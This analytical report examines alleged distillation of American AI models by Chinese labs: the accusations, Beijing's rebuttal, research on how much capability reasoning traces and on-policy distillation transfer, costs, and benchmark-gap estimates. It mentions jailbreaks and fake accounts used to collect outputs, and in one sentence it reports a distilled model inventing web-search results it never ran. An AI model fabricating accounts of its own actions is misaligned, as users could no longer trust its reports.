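Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, including the three that Anthropic had accused. He came away thinking distillation was mainly a response to the shortage of expert-written data that Remler and Hayum also describe. One team told him it had tried Chinese data vendors and found their work poor. Independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax therefore took data from American models, while laboratories inside large technology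 companies could use data their parent companies already had, such as ByteDance's video.

Xu expected blocking distillation to set the independent companies back for a while, until Chinese vendors filled the gap. By July, Lambert and Brand were hearing of new Chinese data firms, which fits that prediction. Alibaba's case fits Xu's account much less well. Xu wrote that Anthropic had not caught any of the big companies' laboratories, but in its June letter Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign of all. Either the big companies are short of data too, or they distil even when they have plenty.

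Chinese developers have also invented methods that they could not have learned from another model's outputs. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention and sparse attention, two designs that reduce the memory and computation a model needs to handle long texts. Epoch also credits DeepSeek with real inventions. Such designs do more to explain why Chinese models are cheap to run than to explain what the models can do.

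The main example for this side is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. It came second on one general index of model quality and third on another, and Lambert concluded in Interconnects that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". According to The Decoder, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, credited a small and talented team with strong research in reinforcement learning, architecture and data. Both know the field well, but K3's high rankings don't show where its abilities came from.

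Lambert's argument about dates is stronger. The US agencies say that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train K3, but he thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have had any effect. Even if he is right, earlier Claude models could have contributed. He and Brand also list other likely causes, such as chips that Chinese companies smuggled in or used in countries like Malaysia, and having few customers, which leaves more computing power for training. These are plausible, but like distillation they are hard for outsiders to measure.

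### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, which The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that companies had written software to automate it and employed people to prepare the training material.

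In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built a set of 10,750 bilingual examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate AI agents on programming problems. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams because they pay for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

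Beijing encourages some distillation. In January 2026 eight government agencies published a policy package for AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial uses, and Shanghai and Shenzhen promote ways of using less computing power. The government documents contain no instruction to distil American models. They seem intended to put small, cheap models into factories, a goal far short of matching the frontier.

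The review did not settle how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an obvious reason to prefer its own account. The papers Cheung collected reveal little about the best Chinese models because they mostly involve old teacher models and narrow tasks. Chinese developers are worried enough to have asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

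### Beijing's answer and the charge of double standards

China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the joint advisory on 9 September 2026, the day after its publication. A spokesperson called the accusation "baseless and without legal basis" and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect private companies and a monopoly on computing power. It also objected to the geographic restrictions in American companies' user agreements as unfair. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry warned that China "will surely take resolute countermeasures" if the United States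 suppresses Chinese companies on this pretext, but it did not specify the countermeasures.

Most of the statement defends distillation, and little of it addresses what the six companies did. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning came closer to a denial when she attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", as quoted in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

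The ministry is right that the technique is normal. Lambert notes in *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight ones. Microsoft's July 2026 open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, calls distillation "a widely used technique", and its signatories include OpenAI and Google, which have both complained of distillation by others. But a normal technique can still make a large difference, and companies everywhere use distillation because it works.

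The first part of the charge of double standards is that American companies distil Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines, an American developer, used answers from Kimi K2.5 to start the fine-tuning of its Inkling model. The obvious reply, which Sequoia also gives, is that Moonshot publishes Kimi for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit comparable use of their models. Fudan University adds the case of Cursor, which built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5. However, Cursor downloaded Kimi's weights and continued training them rather than distilling the model, and at first it failed to mention this.

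The other part concerns the material on which American models were trained. Anthropic faced a lawsuit from authors over some 7 million pirated books and agreed in September 2025 to a proposed settlement of $1.5 billion. When it accused the Chinese laboratories five months later, Elon Musk asked how the laboratories dared "steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders". The accusation of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't make the Chinese companies' conduct acceptable. The lawsuit suggests a way to treat both cases alike. The court held that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but let the claims about acquiring and storing pirated copies go ahead. By the same reasoning, the Chinese campaigns are objectionable because of the fake accounts, the jailbreaks and the breach of terms, and training on a model's answers need not be wrong in itself. Lambert takes this view and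 would prefer to call the conduct "jailbreaking or abuse".

American developers can still be criticized for unevenly enforcing their terms against building competing models. Lambert says these terms went largely unenforced for years, and that before the Chinese cases he knew of only one prominent company whose access a supplier had restricted.

Most of this dispute would disappear in an access bargain, because the recipient state's account would be legitimate. The supplier could then object only to a breach of the terms, and a recipient that considered distillation a normal way to learn might refuse a term against it.

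### Whether a copy must trail

Xu writes that a student model "can never be more capable than the teacher model". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument about China on the day of the joint advisory, saying that "they can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. The record so far is consistent with this. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. But Chinese developers have far fewer chips, so they would probably trail whether they distilled or not.

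Distillation can help a follower do more than catch up, because a student model can surpass its teacher. A student trained only to imitate can do little better than match its teacher, but a developer can also reward it for correct answers, which can keep improving it after it has caught up. In *Dr. OPD* (2026), a small model trained to follow the teacher's corrections selectively, based on its own successes, overtook a larger teacher in mathematics, while one trained only to imitate remained well behind. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports a similar result with a teacher almost four times the student's size. But in *Beyond the Teacher* (2026), students that had passed their teacher lost much of the lead as distillation continued, because the training kept penalizing successful choices that the teacher would not have made.

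Those are small models, but Lambert thinks the same thing has happened commercially. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than its larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of this to distillation from internal versions of Opus. He thinks it is unlikely, though possible, that Chinese companies will pass the American frontier this way. Epoch also observes that catching up makes it easier to overtake later, since a developer that spent less on reaching the frontier can spend more on going beyond it.

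Surpassing a teacher model is much easier than surpassing the frontier, because the leading developers keep improving their models. In a bargain, however, the teacher is the supplied model, so a recipient that surpassed it would have a domestic lag shorter than the supply lag and a better model than the one it had accepted as compensation. To do this, the recipient would need chips, well-designed practice problems and people who can run reinforcement learning at scale. Lambert says the Chinese laboratories have excellent systems for this, but most potential recipients do not.

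Xu instead argues that if Chinese companies come to depend on distillation, they may never learn the techniques they would need to lead, so cutting them off could make them stronger competitors in the long run. Lambert relays this argument with some sympathy, and the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers similarly warned their own side that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. A supplier might therefore tolerate some distillation, but this would gain it time at most if, as Xu also expects, the people who build the student models eventually surpass their teachers "whether the teacher keeps teaching or not".

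## How much capability passes from a model's outputs to a student

Both sides of the dispute mostly infer the value of distillation from how Chinese companies behaved and how good their finished models are. Researchers who train their own student models can measure it more directly, because they know the starting model and the data and can vary each separately. Nearly all their student models are small, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and most of the tests are in mathematics. The results are therefore a better guide to which methods work than to how close a well-funded state could get to the frontier.

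A higher score after distillation can mean that the student learned something new from the teacher, or that the training drew out an ability the student already had from pre-training. Drawing out an existing ability takes far less data, and another teacher might have done it just as well. Few of the experiments separate these explanations, but some of the figures allow a guess.

### Answers alone

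The best-known experiment is now mostly of historical interest. In 2023 several small groups claimed to have nearly matched ChatGPT by training open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training students of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the training did not improve the students' scores on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however much data the researchers added.

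The students had learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student trained on the most data also used a list 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The student sounded just as authoritative as ChatGPT, and crowdworkers without expert knowledge missed its mistakes.

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better than imitating it broadly. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter student's score on that test from 20 to 27, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. Training on the broad conversations lowered the student's score to 15.

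Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers should build a stronger base model rather than collect more answers. They expected imitation to work well for anyone with a strong base, and open-weight bases have improved a lot since then. Their results still look sound for training on answers without reasoning. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on the final answers of recent commercial models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose only from 0.76% to 3.43%.

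### Reasoning traces

When Allouah and colleagues included the teacher's reasoning, the same student scored between 52% and 55%. The teachers were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The reasoning was the summary that commercial providers show to users, so a student does not need the full trace to benefit.

This gain looks larger than it is, because the untrained student's score of 0.76% on school arithmetic is far too low for a model of its size. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives 79% for an older Qwen base model that also has 3 billion parameters, and 55% for a Llama base model with 8 billion. The untrained student was probably answering immediately or in a form that the test did not accept, and the summaries taught it to work through the problem. The student gained much less on MATH, a harder set of problems.

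DeepSeek's own students are better evidence of how much capability full traces can pass on. After building R1, the company trained several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 filtered examples of R1's output. The distillation was authorised and nothing was hidden, so the results show roughly the most an outsider could expect from traces of that quality. The Qwen team later tested these students, and one of them can be compared with a model that Alibaba post-trained in the usual way from the same 14-billion-parameter base.

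| Test | Same base, Alibaba's post-training | Same base, trained on R1's output | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.2 | 69.7 | 79.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 45.5 | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveBench (mixed general tasks) | 42.2 | 52.3 | 71.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.0 | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 58.7 | 49.5 | 56.9 |
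| Multi-IF (instructions in several languages) | 55.5 | 29.8 | 67.7 |

The student closed most of the gap with R1 in competition mathematics, about half of it in science, and a third on general tasks. It was worse than Alibaba's version at following instructions and using tools, probably because R1's examples contained little of either. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, and the Qwen team was testing a competitor's models, but the differences are large and the pattern matches the 2023 results. A student improves most on the skills that the data covers, and it can get worse at others.

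*What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), a survey of published experiments, reports that DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model in two ways. The version trained on R1's output scored 25 points higher than the one trained by reinforcement learning alone, and it needed far less computing power. The survey also cites a study in which 920 distilled examples were enough for a student of that size to beat several models trained by reinforcement learning. Because so few examples cannot contain much knowledge, they must mostly have shown the student how to use knowledge it already had.

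This may also be why distilled students are brittle. The survey cites experiments in which models trained on worked examples lost up to 79.5% of their performance on unfamiliar variants of a task, while models trained by reinforcement learning gained between 3.5% and 11%. It also reports that a student model distilled from R1 did worse on medical questions than the base model.

OpenAI, unlike DeepSeek, hid the reasoning of its o1 models. In *O1 Replication Journey*, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University project, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) therefore prompted one of these models to write out its reasoning at length. They trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on tens of thousands of these traces. The trained model solved 13 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, compared with 12 for OpenAI's o1-preview.

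According to the paper's title, the student surpassed o1-preview, but the results table lists the student as distilled from o1-mini, which solved 21 problems. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) also notes that beating o1-preview does not mean the student beat its teacher. The student's one-problem lead over o1-preview could also be luck, and the table omits the base model's score, so it doesn't show how much the traces added.

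The researchers used the 10,750 bilingual examples in a separate experiment, which tested whether a model trained on mathematical reasoning would improve at other tasks. Three experts rated answers to 100 planning-heavy requests, and the average rating rose from 81.6 to 88.0 on one half of the requests and from 77.2 to 87.2 on the other. Scores on three tests of factual accuracy were flat or lower, with the largest drop from 69.1% to 62.7%. Longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to make things up, including the results of web searches it had never run.

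Huang and colleagues call this strong generalisation, but it looks more like a repeat of the 2023 finding with experts in place of crowdworkers. People preferred the answers, though their factual accuracy had not improved. Huang and colleagues did find one gain that style would not explain, which was that the student resisted false premises in questions slightly more often than before.

### Records of tool use

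A record of tool use (often called a trajectory) shows a model deciding to search, running a program, reading the error message and trying something else. The tools usually run on the customer's machines, so the supplier has to send the customer every call, and the customer already has every result. The supplier can hide the reasoning between calls, but it cannot hide the calls without making the product useless.

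Making such records without a teacher takes a lot of work. According to the survey, Moonshot built simulated tools and users for its Kimi K2 model, generated conversations between them and a model, and had another model filter out the failures. A developer that collects a stronger model's records can skip some of this work, but it still needs to give the teacher realistic tasks and working software.

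*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (November 2026) is the most careful test of how much a closed teacher adds. During training, the student could consult a stronger model on long tasks in five domains. The researchers then tested it without this adviser, and removed one part of the method at a time. With the adviser available during training but rewards as the only training signal, the student succeeded on 47.5% of tasks. It reached 55.4% when it imitated the adviser's replies, and 59.8% when the training instead scored its own attempts in light of the advice. A student that had no adviser and learned from its own successes reached 52.1%, so the teacher added 7.7 points.

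Weaker students depend more on a teacher. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (October 2026), a study of web-browsing agents, explains that a student with 4 billion parameters solves too few realistic web tasks to learn from its own successes. But a frontier model's text may suit the student poorly, because the student would rarely write such text itself. The study therefore keeps the teacher's guidance close to the student's own situations and wording.

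The same idea helps in mathematics. In *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026), closed teachers produced several solutions to each problem, and a student with 1.5 billion parameters trained on whichever was most predictable to it. This added about 4 points on average over ordinary distillation. Predictability may partly explain Lambert's observation that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

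### The teacher as corrector

Imitation has a weakness that more data doesn't fix. The student only ever sees good solutions from the beginning, so when it makes its own mistake halfway through a problem, nothing in its training has shown it how to recover. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores or corrects them. If the teacher's probabilities are available, a common way to do this is to minimise

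$$L = \sum_t \sum_i q_i^{(t)} \log \frac{q_i^{(t)}}{p_i^{(t)}}$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of the student's own attempt, and $q_i^{(t)}$ and $p_i^{(t)}$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $i$ at that point. The loss is zero when the two agree everywhere, and it is large where the student is confident of a step that the teacher thinks unlikely.

The Qwen team compared this method with reinforcement learning on a student with 8 billion parameters. Both runs started from the same version of the student, which had already trained on the teacher's answers in the ordinary way, and used only mathematics and coding problems.

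| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation (the starting point) | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

The survey reports 74.4% for on-policy distillation and 55.0% for ordinary distillation. Both numbers are right, but the student that reached 74.4% had been trained with both methods. The fairer comparison is with reinforcement learning, which on-policy distillation beat by almost 7 points with a tenth of the compute.

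Alibaba owned the teachers and could read their output probabilities. A recipient using an API usually cannot, so researchers have looked for versions of the method that need only the teacher's text. *SODA* (2026) describes one in which a second model learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student earns rewards when that model mistakes its answers for the teacher's.

The strongest text-only results come from a May 2026 preprint by researchers at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Tencent. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, gave the teacher four of its own answers to a problem along with eight attempts by the student, and had it write a weighted checklist of what a good answer should contain. The teacher then marked each attempt against the checklist, without being told where the attempt came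 from, and the reward for attempt $i$ was the weighted share of items it passed:

$$r_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_{i,k}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$, and $v_{i,k}$ is 1 if the attempt passes that item and 0 if it fails. (The researchers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

In one example, a problem asked for a number $n$ that makes $n^3+3n^2+2n+1$ divisible by 2024. None exists, because the first three terms add up to $n(n+1)(n+2)$, which is always even, so the whole expression is odd. One attempt factorised the expression correctly but did not complete the proof. Another invented a derivation and guessed 337. Scored against a checklist, they got 17/22 (0.77) and 5/22 (0.23), whereas a teacher asked for a single overall score gave them 0.70 and 0.55. The second attempt's good presentation hid its bad logic when the teacher gave only a single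 score.

With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters improved from 24.2% to 65.0% on AIME 2024. On graduate-level science questions it improved only from 35.7% to 36.5%, although the researchers had also trained it on science problems. The method improved a mostly procedural skill far more than one that depends on knowledge.

Even in mathematics, much of the 41-point gain was probably ability the student already had. Qwen3 models can answer with or without an extended reasoning stage, and Hong and colleagues ran the student with that stage turned off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives 73.8% for the same model with the stage turned on, before any of this training, which is higher than the student scored after training.

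The comparison between methods is more informative, because every method started from the same student. An open-weight teacher averaged 56.5% on four competition tests, and the student averaged 15.6% before training. Training on the teacher's answers raised the student's average to 17.3%, training to match the teacher's probabilities raised it to 32.8%, and the text-only checklist raised it to 45.9%. The checklist run needed about 1,600 training examples to equal the probability-based run's best AIME 2024 score, which took 15,400 examples. Hong and colleagues found that the teacher's probabilities were worse than chance at identifying correct attempts, because they were higher for fluent reasoning than for correct reasoning in an unfamiliar style. If this holds for larger models, a supplier gains less than it might expect by withholding probabilities.

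If each answer, checklist and grade takes one request, each problem needs 13, and the full set of about 17,000 problems needs only about 220,000. That is similar in scale to the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, which Lambert thought too few for anything beyond an experiment. A student this small gets most of the benefit from that many requests. For a frontier-scale run, grading would cost at least a hundred times as much.

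### What the data costs

One million reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each, slightly more traces than DeepSeek used for its students, would total 10 billion tokens and cost $200,000 at $20 per million tokens. If the recipient filters carefully and discards half the traces as wrong, repetitive or guessed, a million usable ones would cost $400,000.

Without a teacher model, the recipient could pay people to write solutions. Assuming each solution takes an hour and labor costs $50 an hour, a million solutions would cost $50 million and occupy 500 people for a year, and many would be worse than a frontier model's. Huang and colleagues discuss two other sources of solutions, searching through many possible solution paths and having several models debate a problem, and judge distillation to be cheaper and more reliable.

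The recipient could also do what DeepSeek did. According to the survey, the company ran reinforcement learning on a base model of 671 billion parameters for thousands of steps, with 512 attempts in each, and filtered the results. That is a few million attempts, so the run produced perhaps a few times as much text as the recipient would be buying. By buying the text, the recipient would save more on the work that came before the run, which was building a base model good enough for the method to work and running the failed experiments that taught the company how to do it.

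The cheapest alternative is an open-weight teacher, which the recipient can run on its own chips without permission. The supplied model is only worth distilling where it is better than the best open-weight models or better suited to a particular skill. This limits how much capability a supplier gives away, but it offers no protection for capabilities in which open models are weak.

### What the outputs do not supply

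A recipient still needs a strong base model. DeepSeek trained its students on the same teacher's output, but their AIME 2024 scores rose with the size of the base model, from 28.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 50.4% at 8 billion, 69.7% at 14 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion. On the tool-calling test, the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 14.0% and the 32-billion-parameter student scored 53.5%.

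The recipient also needs chips, though surprisingly few for this kind of work. The computation for one pass through a set of training text is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in use and $D$ the number of tokens. For a base with 32 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of traces, this comes to about $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations. A data-centre chip of the Nvidia H100 class, at a realistic 40% of its peak speed, does some $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so the job takes about 1,300 chip-hours. A cluster of 64 chips would finish in a day, for about $4,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. The traces would cost fifty times as much as the training.

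The Qwen team pre-trained its models on 36 trillion tokens, which is 3,600 times more text. If the 32-billion-parameter model went through all of it once, the same formula gives almost 5 million chip-hours, or over $14 million. A recipient that starts from an open-weight base avoids this expense, and its own training run falls far below any limit aimed at pre-training.

The later stages take more computing time, but not much more at this scale. On 64 chips, the Qwen team's on-policy distillation run would take 28 hours and its reinforcement learning run would take 12 days. If training time rose in proportion to model size, reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter student would take about seven weeks on the same chips.

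Larger base models are harder to train because they need more memory. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, so it needs little more computation than a 32-billion-parameter model. But all the parameters have to be in memory, which takes about 17 chips with 80 gigabytes each, not counting the working data that training requires. The biggest open models are too large for a university laboratory, although a national computing centre could manage them.

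Skilled people are a more serious limit for most states. In experiments by Hong and colleagues using the same teacher, rewarding a student for fooling a second model gained 3 points on AIME 2024, while the checklist method gained 41. A team that chose the first method would have concluded that distillation hardly works. But the researchers have published their code, and simply asking the teacher to judge each attempt gained 38 points, so a competent team need not invent anything. The Shanghai paper has ten authors, whereas the Qwen report lists 60 core contributors, who also had to build the base models.

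Crowdworkers in the 2023 study rated the imitation model about as good as ChatGPT, and so did GPT-4 when used as a judge. A government that neglected evaluation and relied on demonstrations would be misled in the same way. It would need hard tests with checkable answers in the fields it cares about, and specialists who can tell when a fluent answer is wrong. The supplied model could help write and mark these tests, but it could not be relied on to detect gaps in its own knowledge.

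A recipient state with a few dozen engineers, about a hundred chips and less than a million dollars for traces could therefore make an open-weight model clearly better at a chosen skill, provided the skill involves procedures that can be checked, as in mathematics, coding or tool use. The Reuters review in The Straits Times describes similar use in China, where developers preserve selected skills in smaller systems but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. The recipient would gain little of the knowledge its base model lacks or of a frontier model's breadth. To get those, it would have to pre-train a larger base model or wait for someone to release one.

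## How much of the narrowing gap distillation explains

Distillation can make a small model much better at a chosen skill. If it also matters near the frontier, the lag of Chinese models should have shrunk while their developers were collecting outputs from American models, and grown again once American companies got better at stopping them. Public scores for both countries' models fit neither prediction well.

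### The gap in points

SCSP estimated the American lead by eye from a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. The lead was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Much of the early fall has little to do with the frontier, because the starting figure mostly reflects how recently Chinese companies had begun to release models. In Epoch AI's data as of September 2026, the best Chinese model in early September 2023 had only 13 billion parameters, and by the end of that month Alibaba's Qwen-14B had cut the lead to under 14 points.

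The same data show what happened afterwards.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Best US model | US lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | o1, 142.7 | 9.6 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | o1, 142.7 | 3.0 |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 144.8 | o3-pro, 147.5 | 2.7 |
| 18 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 146.1 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | 7.0 |
| 23 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 151.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 10.7 |
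| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 5.2 |

The lead grew from 3 points to almost 11 between January 2025 and April 2026, even though the US agencies say the distillation campaigns began in late 2024 and Anthropic reported three of them in February 2026. It halved only when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The November 2025 lead is 7 points here and 9 in SCSP's snapshot because Epoch has since revised both models' scores by about a point.

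Distillation could have contributed a lot even if the American lead held steady or grew slowly. Chinese companies have much less computing power than their American rivals, so they might have fallen further behind without distillation.

If distillation were the main cause of Chinese progress, the companies that collected the most model outputs should have improved the most. Anthropic's counts and Epoch's scores allow a crude test of this.

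| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Best score, 23 February 2026 | Best score, 13 August 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 147.2 | 156.4 | 9.2 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 146.8 | 147.8 | 1.0 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 148.2 | 157.3 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 146.5 | 155.2 | 8.7 |

The American frontier gained 6.3 points over the same period. DeepSeek, with the fewest alleged exchanges, gained nearly as much as Alibaba, and MiniMax gained almost nothing. Anthropic's counts leave out what the companies took from OpenAI and Google, and MiniMax's February score may already have reflected part of its benefit. Even so, the number of exchanges a company collected from Claude predicts very little about its progress.

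### Why estimates in months disagree

A supplier has to convert a lag in points into months before using it. Published estimates for Chinese models in 2026 range from about one month to eleven, mostly because they use different tests and ways of counting.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government from within NIST. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and assumes that model $i$ solves task $j$ with probability

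$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's capability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. It estimates all of these together from the test results, fits a line through the capabilities of leading American models over time, and measures how far back on that line the Chinese model's capability falls. ECI works in a similar way, but also allows some benchmarks to separate models more sharply than others.

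In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, it looked level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and they included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. On one of these, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two models were almost equal in competition mathematics.

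CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests it may have a political agenda. The article contrasts the widening gap CAISI found with a chart from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, that shows a roughly constant gap. But V4 Pro scored 149.2 on Epoch's ECI and GPT-5 scored 150.0, which supports CAISI's placement of V4 Pro. V4 Pro was not China's best model on the index, however. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, was level with GPT-5 Pro, which came out in October 2025, so it lagged by about six and a half months.

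Estimates for Kimi K3 vary more widely. The independent blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated most of those below in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

| Comparison | K3's lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, against the nearest US models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, between trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI, against the nearest US models | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI, between trend lines | 6.1 |
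| ECI, time for Chinese models to reach Mythos Preview | 11 |

Chinese models are relatively good at agentic tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The last row is a forecast of how long after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April a Chinese model will match it, whereas the other rows are based on when American models were at K3's level. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, so any lag measured from the announcement leaves those weeks out.

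The number of months a point gap represents also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months since January 2026. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal almost seven months. But the American frontier rose 8.7 points in the five months to late April, or about 20 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take less than five months.

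Measures of relative performance are even less useful. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. That percentage can't be converted to months without knowing how quickly scores on the scale rise.

Finally, a lag measured backwards grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. On 15 July, the best Chinese model was seven to eight months behind on ECI. K3 cut this to about five the next day. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months, comparing Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5. That is close to the seven-month average Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025. The drop after K3 looks more like a temporary dip in the lag than the start of a steady decline.

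### Kimi K3

K3 is still the best test case, because US officials have named both the teacher and the student. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that, before K3's release, American leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lag. SCSP scores K3 at 158 and Claude Fable 5 at 163. That five-point gap equals 4.3 months at 14 points a year, or 4 months at 15, the rate in an earlier Epoch estimate.

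These figures look more precise than they are. Epoch's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The American trend line passed the lower score in early December 2025 and the upper one in mid-April 2026, so uncertainty about K3's score alone allows a lag of three to seven months. Informed guesses fall within that range. Nathan Lambert, in his Interconnects article, put the gap at three to five months, down from an earlier six to nine. The AI commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at four or more, with six as the best guess.

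A White House official and the US agencies have both accused Moonshot of using Fable 5 to build K3. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation, according to Lin (2026), in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. This denial only concerns what caused the gains, so Moonshot could have collected Claude's answers and still believe that they contributed little.

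The dates support Lambert's view that Fable 5 appeared too late to matter much. Anthropic released it on 9 June, and Moonshot released K3 37 days later, on 16 July. Anthropic cut off all its customers after three days to comply with the Commerce Secretary's order, so collectors had only those days and the time remaining after access resumed. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot must have done most or all of its pre-training before Fable 5 was available.

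Moonshot could still have used Fable 5's answers late in K3's post-training. If K3 uses ten times as many parameters per token as a 32-billion-parameter model, one pass through 10 billion tokens of answers would take about 13,000 hours of chip time, or roughly a day on 512 chips. Moonshot would also have needed time to filter the answers and test the result. Fable 5 could therefore have improved K3's late post-training without contributing much to its general ability.

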